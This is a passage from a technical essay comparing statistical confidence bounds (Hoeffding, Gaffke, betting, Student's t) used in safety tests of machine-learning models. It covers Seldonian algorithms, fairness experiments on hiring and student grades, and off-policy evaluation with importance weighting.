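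The guarantee holds for any ranking, but some rankings give much tighter bounds than others. If the tester ranks samples by their Anderson bound, the new bound is never looser than Anderson's. The two are equal when the tester knows only the upper end of the range. If the tester also knows that no case scores below zero, the new bound can be far tighter. For the graded sample, the new bound is 0.050 and Anderson's is 0.131.

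When scores cannot be negative, a harmless sample, in which every score is zero, ranks below every other sample. The maximum is therefore 1 − uₙ, and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the Clopper–Pearson value. The model passes after 299 harmless cases, even though the score could have been anything between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no scores ranked by their average, the bound equals the Clopper–Pearson value for any number of harms, because the maximum always comes from a sample with as many harms as the observed one.

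Phan and colleagues simulated scores from right-skewed, uniform and left-skewed distributions on 0 to 1, with 10,000 samples at each sample size. With Anderson's ranking, their bound was on average below Anderson's for right-skewed scores and close to it for left-skewed ones. It was below both Hoeffding's bound and Maurer and Pontil's for all three distributions. Their bound was substantially tighter when they instead ranked samples by the average of the squared scores.

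These bounds take more computing, because each draw of u requires solving an optimisation problem. With Anderson's ranking, this problem is a linear programme, and 10,000 draws for a sample of 50 take a few seconds. The draws also introduce a small random error, which the tester has to adjust for. Since U depends on the sample only through its rank, a tester who uses the same n repeatedly can compute a table in advance.

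### Betting against a hypothesised mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether the true mean could be as high as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each case that its score will be below m. If Xᵢ is the score and λᵢ the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

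1 + λᵢ(m − Xᵢ).

For scores between 0 and 1, λᵢ can range from 0 to 1/(1 − m), the largest bet that cannot make the wealth negative. Whatever the bets, the gambler breaks even on average if the true mean is m, and loses on average if it is above m. In both cases the expected final wealth is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A gambler who turns one unit into 20 has therefore ruled out m with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the lowest m above which the gambler rules out every mean.

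Suppose 11 cases score 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.8 and then six more zeros. To test m = 0.4, the gambler always bets three quarters of the maximum, so λ is 1.25. Each harmless case multiplies the wealth by 1.5, the score of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.25, and the score of 0.8 halves it. The wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 2.81 and 4.22, drops to 2.11 at the fifth case, and then grows to 24.0 by the eleventh. This is above 20, so the gambler rules out a mean of 0.4. At m = 0.38 the same strategy ends with 18.0, which is not enough to rule out that mean. The upper bound is 0.387, compared with 0.460 from Hoeffding's inequality.

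Hoeffding's proof also fits this framework. Each score X multiplies the gambler's wealth by e^(λ(m − X) − λ²/8), and by Hoeffding's lemma the mean of this factor is at most 1 when the true mean is m. For most distributions it is less than 1, so the gambler plays at unfavourable odds and takes longer to reach 20. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this loss by using a fair game, in which the mean factor is exactly 1. They also let the bets depend on earlier scores, so the gambler can bet more when those scores have varied little. They prove that, with suitable bets, the intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's in all sufficiently large samples.

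The bound is valid for any betting strategy, but its tightness depends on the bets. In the running example, a gambler who always bets the maximum rules out a 1% harm rate after 299 harmless cases. But a single case with a score of 1 would bankrupt this gambler, and no later evidence could then rule out any mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore cap the bets and suggest half or three quarters of the maximum as reasonable limits. A gambler who always bets the cap needs 595 harmless cases if the cap is half the maximum and 397 if it is three quarters. If one case is harmful, the totals rise to 734 and 582, compared with 473 for Clopper–Pearson. For the graded sample, the same two strategies give upper bounds of 0.068 and 0.050.

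Unlike the exact bound, betting lets the tester look at the results as they arrive. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the true mean is m, a gambler betting against m has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The tester can therefore keep adding cases until the bets rule out every mean above the limit, as long as each bet is fixed before the tester sees the next score.

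Betting strategies that work well over many rounds can be poor for a small, fixed sample. *STaR-Bets* (2025) argues that earlier methods, which try to do nearly as well as the best constant bet, give wider intervals than necessary in this setting. It designs bets for a sample size known in advance.

### Gaffke's bound and its proof

In 2005, Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound that needs neither a ranking nor a betting strategy. The tester adds an imaginary case with the worst possible score, b, to the sample, then gives the n + 1 cases random weights that sum to 1, with all such sets of weights equally likely. The bound U is the value that the weighted average stays at or below with probability 1 − δ. For the graded sample, U is 0.042.

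The weighted average has the same distribution as m(x, u), so Gaffke's bound is the method of Phan and colleagues without the search over other samples. Erik Learned-Miller and Philip Thomas rediscovered it in that form in 2019. The proof described above relies on the search, so it does not apply to Gaffke's bound. In 2021, Phan and colleagues called the bound remarkably tight but listed it among those that lacked a proof of coverage.

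Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved the bound in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, which settled Gaffke's conjecture. Their theorem applies to independent, non-negative variables whose means are all at most 1. For any given sample, add one zero to the values and let K be the probability that their average, using the random weights, is at most 1. The theorem is that K is at most α with probability at most α, for every α and every sample size. To obtain the upper bound on harm, the tester applies the theorem to (b − Xᵢ)/(b − m), which is non-negative and has a mean of at most 1 whenever the true mean of the scores is m or more. The tester rules out m if K is at most δ.

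This argument requires only that the scores are independent and never exceed b. The scores need no lower limit and can have different distributions. For yes-or-no scores, the bound equals Clopper–Pearson's, so the model also passes after 299 harmless cases. For a cost that runs from 0 to 10, with a limit of 0.01 on its average, the model passes after 2,995 harmless cases, compared with 8,609 under Maurer and Pontil's bound and about 1.5 million under Hoeffding's.

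*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaffke's bound with betting. For independent scores and a fixed sample size, the betting bound remains valid even if the gambler chooses the best constant bet after seeing all the data. Gaffke's bound is never looser than this one, and in the graded sample the two nearly coincide, at 0.0417 and 0.0418. The paper also proves that Gaffke's margin approaches that of the normal approximation as n grows, while the empirical Bernstein margin stays wider even in the limit.

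Ming and colleagues construct another valid interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and is narrower for some samples, though they find that such improvements make little practical difference. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that any valid bound that improves on Gaffke's must rank some samples differently. A tester who accepts Gaffke's ranking of which samples look more harmful therefore cannot get a tighter guarantee.

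### Simulated widths

Louis Abraham's *Exact, narrow and fast* compares intervals for scores that can be 0, ½ or 1. Abraham calculated coverage for 3,321 distributions of these scores by listing every possible outcome. For two-sided 95% intervals, the table gives the lowest coverage for any of these distributions and the average width.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Average width, n = 10 | Average width, n = 30 |
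|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |

The 94.6% figure for betting comes from approximations in the calculation, not from a failure of the guarantee. At n = 10, the empirical Bernstein interval covers the whole scale, so it gives no information about the mean. Gaffke's interval is only 5% to 7% wider than Student's, whose coverage falls to 31% for some distributions even with 30 cases. Much of the extra width that a guarantee seems to require therefore comes from using Hoeffding's bound.

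Ming and colleagues compared Gaffke's interval with newer methods, including the bets from *STaR-Bets*, on five distributions, two of them with yes-or-no outcomes. Gaffke's interval was the shortest at every sample size they tried. Austern and Mackey's interval, which has the same width in the large-sample limit, was on average between 1.18 and 4.40 times as wide as Gaffke's. Ming and colleagues computed it on a coarse grid, which exaggerates the difference somewhat.

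A method guaranteed for all distributions is still somewhat conservative for any particular one. In another simulation, Ming and colleagues drew 30 values from each of seven continuous distributions and applied Gaffke's test at the 5% level to a true hypothesis about the mean. The test wrongly rejected it only 1.6% to 2.8% of the time.

*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) presents a newer interval, based on betting, and describes Gaffke's as the previous state of the art in experiments. The betting interval also approaches the normal approximation in large samples. Its guarantee covers some dependent scores, as long as the expected value of each score given the earlier ones is always the same, whereas the proof for Gaffke's bound requires independence. Neither Abraham nor Ming and colleagues include the betting interval in their comparisons.

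### The bounds on one sample

Gaffke's bound is now quick to compute. The textbook formula for the distribution of the weighted average can lose all accuracy when scores are equal or nearly equal, as they are when most cases are harmless. Abraham's method avoids this problem and takes less than a millisecond at any sample size. Free Python and R packages implement it. They return two-sided intervals, so a tester can get a one-sided bound at δ = 0.05 by requesting a 90% interval and using its upper end.

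The final table shows each bound for the graded sample of 97 zeros and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the number of harmless cases each bound requires in the running example. All the methods assume independent scores, except betting with bets fixed in advance, which requires only that every score have the same expected value given the earlier ones.

Student's bound of 0.020 is less than half of Gaffke's, but it doesn't account for rare, severe harms that the sample may have missed.

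| Bound, δ = 0.05 | Value on the graded sample | Harmless cases needed for a 1% limit | What the tester must know or assume | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.132 | 14,979 | Both ends of the range | One formula |
| Anderson | 0.131 | about 14,950 | Upper end of the range | One constant from a table or simulation, then a sum |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.114 | 862 | Both ends of the range | One formula |
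| Betting, half of the maximum | 0.068 | 595 | Both ends of the range; bets fixed in advance | A numerical search over means |
| Betting, three quarters of the maximum | 0.050 | 397 | Both ends of the range; bets fixed in advance | A numerical search over means |
| Phan and colleagues, Anderson's ranking | 0.050 | 299 | Both ends of the range | Seconds, by simulation |
| Betting, best constant bet in hindsight | 0.042 | 299 | Both ends of the range; sample size fixed in advance | A numerical search over means and bets |
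| Gaffke | 0.042 | 299 | Upper end of the range; sample size fixed in advance | Under a millisecond with Abraham's software |
| Student's t | 0.020 | 2 | A nearly normal sample average; no guarantee | One formula |

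## The case for accepting an approximate guarantee

Student's t bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the scores a safety test usually deals with, but the researchers who designed the test often use it anyway. They explain why in the 2017 preprint and, with some changes, in the supplement to the 2019 paper.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit at or below δ. In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues define a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as one that attempts this with an approximate bound, such as Student's t or the bootstrap. They concede that these are "not real confidence bounds". In 2019, Thomas and colleagues called reliance on the central limit theorem a "reasonable but false" assumption. The theorem is true, but it describes a limit, and the assumption is that the average of a finite sample already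 follows the normal curve. A later tutorial from UMass Amherst changes the wording to "reasonable but possibly false", which is more accurate because the assumption holds exactly for some data.

The 2019 supplement also forbids designers from calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by restricting it to problems where its assumptions hold, if the real problems people will use it on may not satisfy them. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an algorithm based on the t test. Designers should not call it Seldonian on the condition that the sums involved are normally distributed, because in real problems they are only approximately normal. Without this rule the label would mean little, since almost any approximate method is exact for some class of data, and a designer could declare that class to be the method's domain.

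Thomas and colleagues count assumptions such as the known score range that Hoeffding's bound requires as minor and verifiable. That is right for a yes-or-no score, but for other scores the range can be as uncertain as normality, and the rule should apply in those cases too.

Thomas and colleagues also mention a standard weaker than quasi-Seldonian. An algorithm could return any model unless a third party could use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the model breaks the limit, so nobody could prove negligence. In the running example, this standard would reject a model with one harm in five cases but not one with one harm in six, and it would pass a model with no test cases. They consider such guarantees unsatisfying and call the quasi-Seldonian approach a "nice middle-ground" between the two extremes.

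The case for accepting an approximate guarantee rests on four claims: guaranteed bounds can require impractical amounts of data, approximate bounds usually fail at close to the specified rate, high-risk medical research already relies on approximate bounds, and a designer can state the assumptions openly.

### How much data a guarantee requires

Thomas and colleagues argue that bounds such as Hoeffding's are too conservative. For some problems, every Seldonian algorithm might then need more data than anyone could collect.

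When a safety check returns No Solution Found, the user keeps the old system, even if the new model would do less harm. If a clinic's current procedure causes harm in 3% of cases and a new model would cause it in 0.5%, keeping the procedure leads to about 25 avoidable harms per thousand patients. *CSPI-MT* (2024) argues that methods that replace an existing decision rule only when a test shows the new one to be better often use safety checks with too little statistical power and keep the existing rule too often. It proposes a test whose power and validity rest on large-sample theory.

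An obvious objection is that some guaranteed bounds need far less data than Hoeffding's inequality. For a model that causes harm in 0.5% of test cases, the exact binomial bound needs about 1,200 cases, compared with 540 for Student's t and 59,915 for Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial bound (1934) and the empirical Bernstein bound (2009) were both available when Thomas and colleagues made their argument. Gaffke's bound, the tightest for graded scores, was not yet available as a guarantee because it was not proved until 2026. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a page of the group's tutorial, lists tighter confidence intervals among the open problems and says that proving one inequality could bring "drastic improvements in data-efficiency".

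Thomas and colleagues could reply that even the tightest guaranteed bound requires a minimum number of cases. In the running example the minimum is 299 harmless cases, so no method can give a guarantee to a clinic with 100. But an approximate bound doesn't help this clinic either, because any rule that approves a model after 100 harmless cases has a 37% chance of approving a model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit. For rare yes-or-no harms, the minimum exists because a small sample gives little information about the harm rate.

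The reply is stronger for graded scores. A guaranteed bound must allow for a few unseen cases at the far end of the range. If the tester has good reason to think the scores cluster symmetrically around their average, this precaution is unnecessary, and it can make the bound much looser when the range is wide and the sample small. An approximate bound then needs less data because it uses what the tester knows about the scores.

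### How often approximate bounds fail

Thomas and colleagues ask designers to make sure that an approximate bound delivers the stated confidence, at least roughly, "for most problems". In a tutorial that sets δ to 0.1, UMass Amherst likewise expects a failure rate below 0.1 "or at least around" it. It adds this qualification because the t test relies on normality.

However, good results on most other problems don't help a user whose problem involves a rare harm, for which the t bound's error rate can be many times δ. Rare harms are also a common reason for wanting a safety test.

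An algorithm can stay within its allowed failure rate even when the bound it uses does not, because it fails only if its candidate breaks the limit and the test still passes it. Suppose the t test passes bad candidates 37% of the time, but only one candidate in ten is bad. The algorithm then returns a bad model in 3.7% of runs, which is less than the 5% the user allowed. The first stage looks for candidates that will pass, so with enough data most of them may well be good.

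This reply gives up one of the design's main attractions, that the limit on false passes holds for any candidate. With a faulty bound, the limit holds only if the first stage rarely proposes bad models, and the user has no guarantee of that. If there is little data, or if the first part of the data doesn't contain the harm, the first stage is likely to make the same mistake as the safety test.

### The medical precedent

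Student's t test and the bootstrap are common throughout the sciences. Thomas and colleagues point to their use in high-risk medical research, citing two studies from 2003. They suggest that if these methods are good enough for decisions about patients, a learning algorithm may use them too.

A method's widespread use is weak evidence that it suits a particular kind of data. Medical researchers often use t tests to compare averages of scores that are not very skewed, such as blood pressure in two groups. For side effects that have not yet occurred in a sample, they have a separate exact method, the rule of three.

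Medical decisions also rarely depend on one test. Regulators usually look at several trials, and doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug is approved. An algorithm with a safety test, however, may return a model based on a single bound. If many hospitals run the same algorithm, each run has its own chance of a false pass.

The precedent is more persuasive as an argument for using the t test rather than no test at all. Most machine-learning algorithms return a model without any test of this kind. A hospital that rejects the t test for lack of a guarantee, and then installs a model on the basis of its average accuracy, has not made its patients safer. But this doesn't justify choosing the t test over an exact bound that needs about twice as many cases.

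### Whether stated assumptions help

Thomas and colleagues recognise that users might not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and that some assumptions would make using it irresponsible. Their remedy is to disclose the assumptions, and they begin the published steps of their own t-test algorithm for regression by noting that it assumes a normally distributed sample statistic.

But the framework is meant to relieve users of statistical work. According to UMass Amherst, the people who apply learning algorithms are often not experts in statistics, and it is unreasonable to expect them to ensure that the systems behave well. A doctor who reads that a bound assumes normality has to decide whether the assumption is acceptable for a particular harm, which is the kind of judgement the framework was meant to take over.

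The distinction also tends to get lost. In the main text of the 2019 paper, a figure caption calls the t-test regression algorithms variants of "our Seldonian algorithm", though it does say that their guarantee holds with "approximately 95% probability". The supplement calls the same algorithms quasi-Seldonian. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass Amherst tutorial, uses a t interval but says that the safety test ensures that the constraints hold. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents software for "provably guaranteeing" users' requirements and names Hoeffding's inequality as an example of the bounds involved. In a tutorial for the same software, UMass Amherst uses Student's t test and notes that the resulting algorithms are "technically quasi-Seldonian", a caveat missing from the description of the toolkit.

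Guaranteed bounds require disclosure too, since a user has to know what range the tester assumed. Software could make disclosure more useful by reporting the number of harmful cases in the safety data next to the result, or by also computing a guaranteed bound and flagging when only the approximate one was low enough to pass.

### The hiring experiment

Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of algorithm on simulated job applicants. Each applicant has an aptitude Y and a résumé score X, and belongs to one of two groups of equal size. Aptitude is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The résumé score is the aptitude plus normal noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm must predict aptitude from the résumé score with a straight line, without knowing the applicant's group.

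The user tolerates a gap of at most 0.1, in either direction, between the groups' average prediction errors, with δ = 0.05. For a line with slope w, the average error is w − 1 in group A and 1 − w in group B, apart from a constant that cancels, so the gap is 2(w − 1). The user's limit therefore allows slopes between 0.95 and 1.05.

Ordinary least squares, which only minimises the squared error, tends towards a slope of 2/3. This slope underestimates group A and overestimates group B, giving a gap of −0.67. Thomas and colleagues found the same average gap when they fitted lines to 10,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 applicants each. More data wouldn't help, because the most accurate line is unfair by this definition. Moving the slope from 2/3 to 0.95 raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91.

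The two algorithms differ mainly in that one uses Hoeffding's bound and the other uses Student's t. The safety test uses 80% of the data. It pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and scores the pair by the difference between their prediction errors. Because the gap between the groups could be too large in either direction, each algorithm computes two upper bounds, each with an allowed error probability of δ/2, or 2.5%.

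Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times at each of several data-set sizes. The Hoeffding algorithm needed data on around 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of its runs, while the t-test algorithm needed around 10,000. The t-test algorithm returned a model that broke the limit in fewer than 5% of runs, and the Hoeffding algorithm never did. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the t-test algorithm offers a good balance between how much data it needs and how far a user can trust its guarantee.

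These results support the first claim for Hoeffding's bound. They are much weaker evidence for the second, because the simulation satisfies the t test's assumption exactly. For any fixed line, the prediction error is a sum of normal variables, so the score of each pair is also normal. Student's bound is therefore exact for any sample of two or more pairs, and the experiment does not show what happens when the scores are not normal.

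The Hoeffding algorithm assumes that the data lie within a fixed range, which is false here. According to the 2019 supplement, aptitudes and résumé scores lie between −3 and 3, but according to the preprint they only "tend to". Under the stated distributions, about 2% of aptitudes and 8% of résumé scores fall outside that range, and no finite range would contain every possible normal value. Under the authors' own rule about labels, the assumed range shouldn't qualify this algorithm as Seldonian for these data.

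The Hoeffding algorithm's bound is still valid in this example because the scores are normal, which is what the t-test algorithm assumes. If every score were between −3 and 3 and the slope were 1, each prediction error would lie between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors would lie between −12 and 12, a width of 24. Hoeffding's proof requires the mean of e^(sZ) to be at most e^(s²(b − a)²/8), where Z is the difference minus its mean and b − a is the width. If Z is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean of e^(sZ) is e^(s²σ²/2), which meets the requirement whenever σ is at most half the width. Here σ is about 1.41 and half the width is 12, so the requirement is met.

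The low failure rates are also weak evidence that the bounds are valid. The first stage chooses a line predicted to pass with room to spare, so few candidates both break the limit and come close to passing. A rough calculation from the published steps suggests that the t-test algorithm would return a limit-breaking line in about one run in a thousand. If the t margin were halved in both stages, each bound would fail 16% of the time instead of 2.5%, but the algorithm would still return a limit-breaking line in only about 1% to 3% of runs. An experiment that checks only whether the failure rate is below 5% would not detect this fault.

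### How much of the gap a tighter bound would close

The 30-fold difference between 300,000 and 10,000 applicants reflects more than the difference between the two bounds, so the next table leaves out the first stage. It assumes that the candidate shows no gap in the safety data, the tester uses a width of 24, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. For each bound, it gives the number of pairs needed to reduce the margin to 0.1 and the size of the whole data set, 40% of which forms one side of the pairs.

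| Bound | Pairs in the safety test | Applicants in the whole data set |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 106,000 | about 266,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | about 5,600 | about 14,000 |
| Gaffke | about 1,060 | about 2,650 |
| Student's t | about 770 | about 1,930 |

The figure for Hoeffding's bound is close to the 300,000 applicants in the experiment, so the bound is the main obstacle in that algorithm. The t-test algorithm needed about five times the minimum in the table. Much of the excess comes from the first stage, which uses only a fifth of the data to find a suitable slope and often chooses one that the safety test rejects. The first stage also doubles the t margin when it predicts whether a line will pass the safety test.

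Replacing Hoeffding's bound with Maurer and Pontil's would therefore close most of the gap. An algorithm that used it might return a model more than half the time with about 20,000 to 25,000 applicants, allowing for the uncertainty of the first stage. That is two to two and a half times as many as the t-test algorithm needs. Gaffke's bound would close almost all of the gap. At 10,000 applicants, Gaffke's margin is 0.047 and Student's is 0.044, so an algorithm using Gaffke's bound would return a model nearly as often as the t-test algorithm.

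The preprint reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which the two algorithms differed much more in how much data they needed. In 2,000 runs, Thomas and colleagues found that the Hoeffding algorithm needed around 500,000 applicants and the t-test algorithm only around 1,500. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe, a problem the 2019 figures don't have. A data set of 1,500 applicants leaves about 600 pairs for the safety test, and the t margin is then 0.11, so even a line with no gap in the sample would fail.

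### Predicting students' grades

The experiments on real data use the records of the 43,303 Brazilian students. In the regression experiment, the task is to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The tolerance for the gap between men and women is 0.05. Thomas and colleagues trained each algorithm on all students but one, predicted the grade of the student left out, and repeated this for every student.

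Three versions of the t-test algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, compared with almost 0.3 for the standard algorithms, which underestimated women relative to men. All three versions returned a model every time, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

However, any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by only one student each, so the repetitions aren't independent tests of the guarantee, and the experiment resembles a single run on one large data set. It shows that the t-test algorithm can find a fairer model in real data, but it can't show how often the algorithm would fail if it were run on new data from the same population.

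Thomas and colleagues did not report a Hoeffding version of this experiment, but it would almost certainly have returned No Solution Found. If predictions are restricted to the grade scale, the difference between two prediction errors lies between −8 and 8. The safety test has at most about 17,300 pairs, for which Hoeffding's margin is 0.165, more than three times the tolerance of 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 470,000 students, which makes this the paper's best example of a guarantee that needs too much data.

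The example also shows how much the choice of bound matters. Suppose individual prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points. With the same number of pairs, Maurer and Pontil's margin would be 0.035, Gaffke's 0.0173 and Student's 0.0169. All three are below the tolerance, and the last two are so close that a university with these data would now gain almost nothing by giving up the guarantee.

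In the classification experiment, the algorithm predicts whether a student's average grade will be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues repeated it with five definitions of fairness:

- Disparate impact: the share of one sex that the model predicts will do well must be at least 80% of the share of the other.
- Demographic parity: these two shares may differ by at most 15 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity: among students who do well, the rate at which the model wrongly predicts a low grade may differ between the sexes by at most 20 points.
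- Predictive equality: the same limit applies to wrong predictions of a high grade among students who do not do well.
- Equalized odds: this combines the two error rates, with a tolerance of 0.35.

For each fairness definition and training-set size, the experiment used 250 training sets drawn from the students and tested the resulting models on a larger set of students not used for training. This design is better suited to measuring failure rates than that of the regression experiment. Both the Hoeffding and the t-test algorithm broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Two existing fairness algorithms, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair models from small training sets, even under definitions they were designed for. Standard classifiers usually returned unfair models at all sizes. In some settings, though, the algorithms with a safety test returned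 fewer models or less accurate ones.

The guarantee requires less extra data here, because the rates are far from zero. Suppose the model predicts success for half of the men and half of the women in the safety data, and the test has to show that the true shares differ by at most 15 percentage points. If we split δ evenly over both ends of the two intervals, Hoeffding's bound needs about 390 students of each sex, and a normal approximation needs about 225. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest possible variance, which a rate of one half has. Exact binomial intervals would narrow the difference further. Thomas and colleagues suggest Maurer and Pontil's bound as a way to return models more often, but at a rate of one half it would be wider than Hoeffding's.

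### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments involves a rare harm. In the hiring experiment, the scores have no skewness. In the grade regression, subtracting one student's error from another's cancels most of any skewness in the errors, provided the distributions for men and women are similar. With 17,300 pairs, even a remaining skewness of 1 would change the t bound's failure rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the classification experiment, the tolerances are 15 points or more, and the sample contains many of both outcomes unless it is very small.

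The main limitation is that the trials cover only one distribution, rather than that there are too few of them. If an algorithm breaks the limit in none of 250 trials, the exact binomial bound puts its failure rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence, but only for the distribution used in those trials. No number of trials on grade predictions would show how the same algorithm behaves when harm occurs in one case in a hundred.

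A more demanding experiment would give the algorithm candidates with a harm rate just above 1% and a few hundred safety cases. With 300 cases, the t test would pass about 20% of such candidates, which can be calculated from the binomial distribution without running the experiment. The exact bound would pass fewer than 5% of them, and it can approve a harmless model with the same number of cases. The main argument for an approximate bound is that a guarantee needs too much data. For a yes-or-no harm this rare, that argument fails at the sample sizes where the t test is most dangerous.

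## Judging a new policy from another policy's data

The argument that a guarantee needs too much data is much stronger when nobody can test the new model directly. A hospital can't try an unproven dosing rule on patients to see whether it is safe, but it may have years of records from its current rule. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make decisions from their consequences, call such a rule a *policy*. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

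The standard method, importance sampling, gives each old record a new score. The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's harm rate, so a safety test can apply any of the bounds described above. But the scores can have a very large range, and their distribution can be very lopsided.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose a clinic's old policy randomly gives 90% of patients a standard dose and the other 10% a high dose. A new policy would give each dose to half of the patients. The standard dose harms 1% of those who receive it and the high dose harms 3%, though the clinic doesn't know this. The old policy's harm rate is therefore 1.2%, and the new policy's would be 2%.

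Importance sampling multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight, the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, for a standard dose and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a high dose. In 1,000 typical records, 900 patients received the standard dose and 9 of them came to harm, while 100 received the high dose and 3 came to harm. The weighted total is 9 × 0.556 + 3 × 5 = 20. Dividing by the 1,000 records gives 2%, the new policy's true rate of harm.

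The method works because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If β(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the old and new policies choose action a, and h(a) is the harm rate of that action, the mean of the weighted score is

Σ β(a) · (π(a)/β(a)) · h(a) = Σ π(a) · h(a).

The clinic has to know β, and the old policy must have some chance of taking each action the new one might take. The records don't have to cover anything else, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the new policy also used a third dose that never appears in the records, the harm from that dose would add nothing to the average, and the estimate would be too low.

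In this example, the weighted scores run from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1. With a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound requires 374,467 harmless records, 25 times as many as in a direct test. Gaffke's bound requires 1,497, five times as many as in a direct test.

### Weights over a sequence of decisions

Many policies make several decisions before the outcome is known. Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the example of a diabetic patient who injects insulin before each of three meals. The outcome of the day depends on all three doses, so its weight is the product of three ratios. For T decisions, the weight is

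w = [π(a₁|o₁)/β(a₁|o₁)] × … × [π(a_T|o_T)/β(a_T|o_T)],

where o_t is what the policy observes before decision t, such as the patient's blood sugar and the size of the meal. The tester doesn't need to know how the patient's body responds to insulin, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. Yeager and colleagues used a computer proof checker to verify that the weighted average is unbiased. They also verified that Hoeffding's bound applies to it if the weighted outcomes have known limits, though they call that bound "notoriously loose".

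If the clinic's patients each receive a sequence of doses, and each dose is chosen as in the example above, the largest possible weight is 5 raised to the power of the number of decisions. The table gives the number of harmless records needed to show that at most 1% of patients come to harm.

| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | Hoeffding | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 374,467 | 1,497 |
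| 3 | 125 | 234 million | about 37,400 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 billion |

With ten decisions, even the tightest guaranteed bound for graded scores is useless.

The weights are also heavily skewed to the right. With ten decisions, 93% of the records contain at most two high doses and so have weights below 0.23. A few very large weights bring the average up to 1. Only about one record in 600 contains five or more high doses, but 62% of patients would receive that many under the new policy.

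Suppose five or more high doses harm 5% of the patients who receive them, and fewer never harm anyone. The new policy's harm rate is then 3.1%, but a sample of 1,000 old records has a 92% chance of containing no harm. In that case every weighted score is zero, so Student's upper bound is also zero and the policy passes.

### Truncating the large values

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found a guaranteed bound that handles large weights for showing that a policy performs well. They tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each attempt has up to 20 decisions and is scored from 0 to 1. At each decision, the new policy can be nearly three times as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action, so the largest possible weighted score is over a billion. In 100,000 recorded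 attempts, however, the largest weighted score was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

The safety test needs a lower confidence bound, the average minus a margin, because the user wants high performance. It returns the new policy only if this bound is at least the performance the user requires.

Thomas and his co-authors replace every weighted score above a threshold c with c itself. This can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the truncated scores is also a lower bound on the true mean. They then apply Maurer and Pontil's bound with c in place of the range. If Yᵢ is the smaller of the i-th score and c, and s is the standard deviation of the Yᵢ, the lower bound is

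L = (average of the Yᵢ) − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Raising the threshold c preserves more of the evidence of good performance but makes the last term larger. The tester can't choose c from the data used to compute the bound L, so Thomas and his co-authors choose it from a twentieth of the records and compute L from the rest. The best threshold for Mountain Car was about 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. The table compares the resulting lower bound with three others at 95% confidence.

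| Method | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil, without truncation | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Performance can't be negative, so the last two bounds give no information. Anderson's lower bound does better because it requires only the lower end of the range, which is zero here. Gaffke's bound also requires only the lower end, and it now gives testers a guaranteed lower bound for non-negative weighted scores without having to choose a threshold.

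Truncation, like capping harm scores, doesn't give a valid upper bound on harm. If harm lies between 0 and 1, a tester can get around this by scoring each record as 1 minus the harm and computing a lower bound on the weighted average. But the weights then add variation even when no patient comes to harm. In the clinic's one-decision example, a tester using this method with a normal approximation would need about 48,000 records to get a margin of 0.01, but only 1,497 harmless records using Gaffke's bound on the harm itself.

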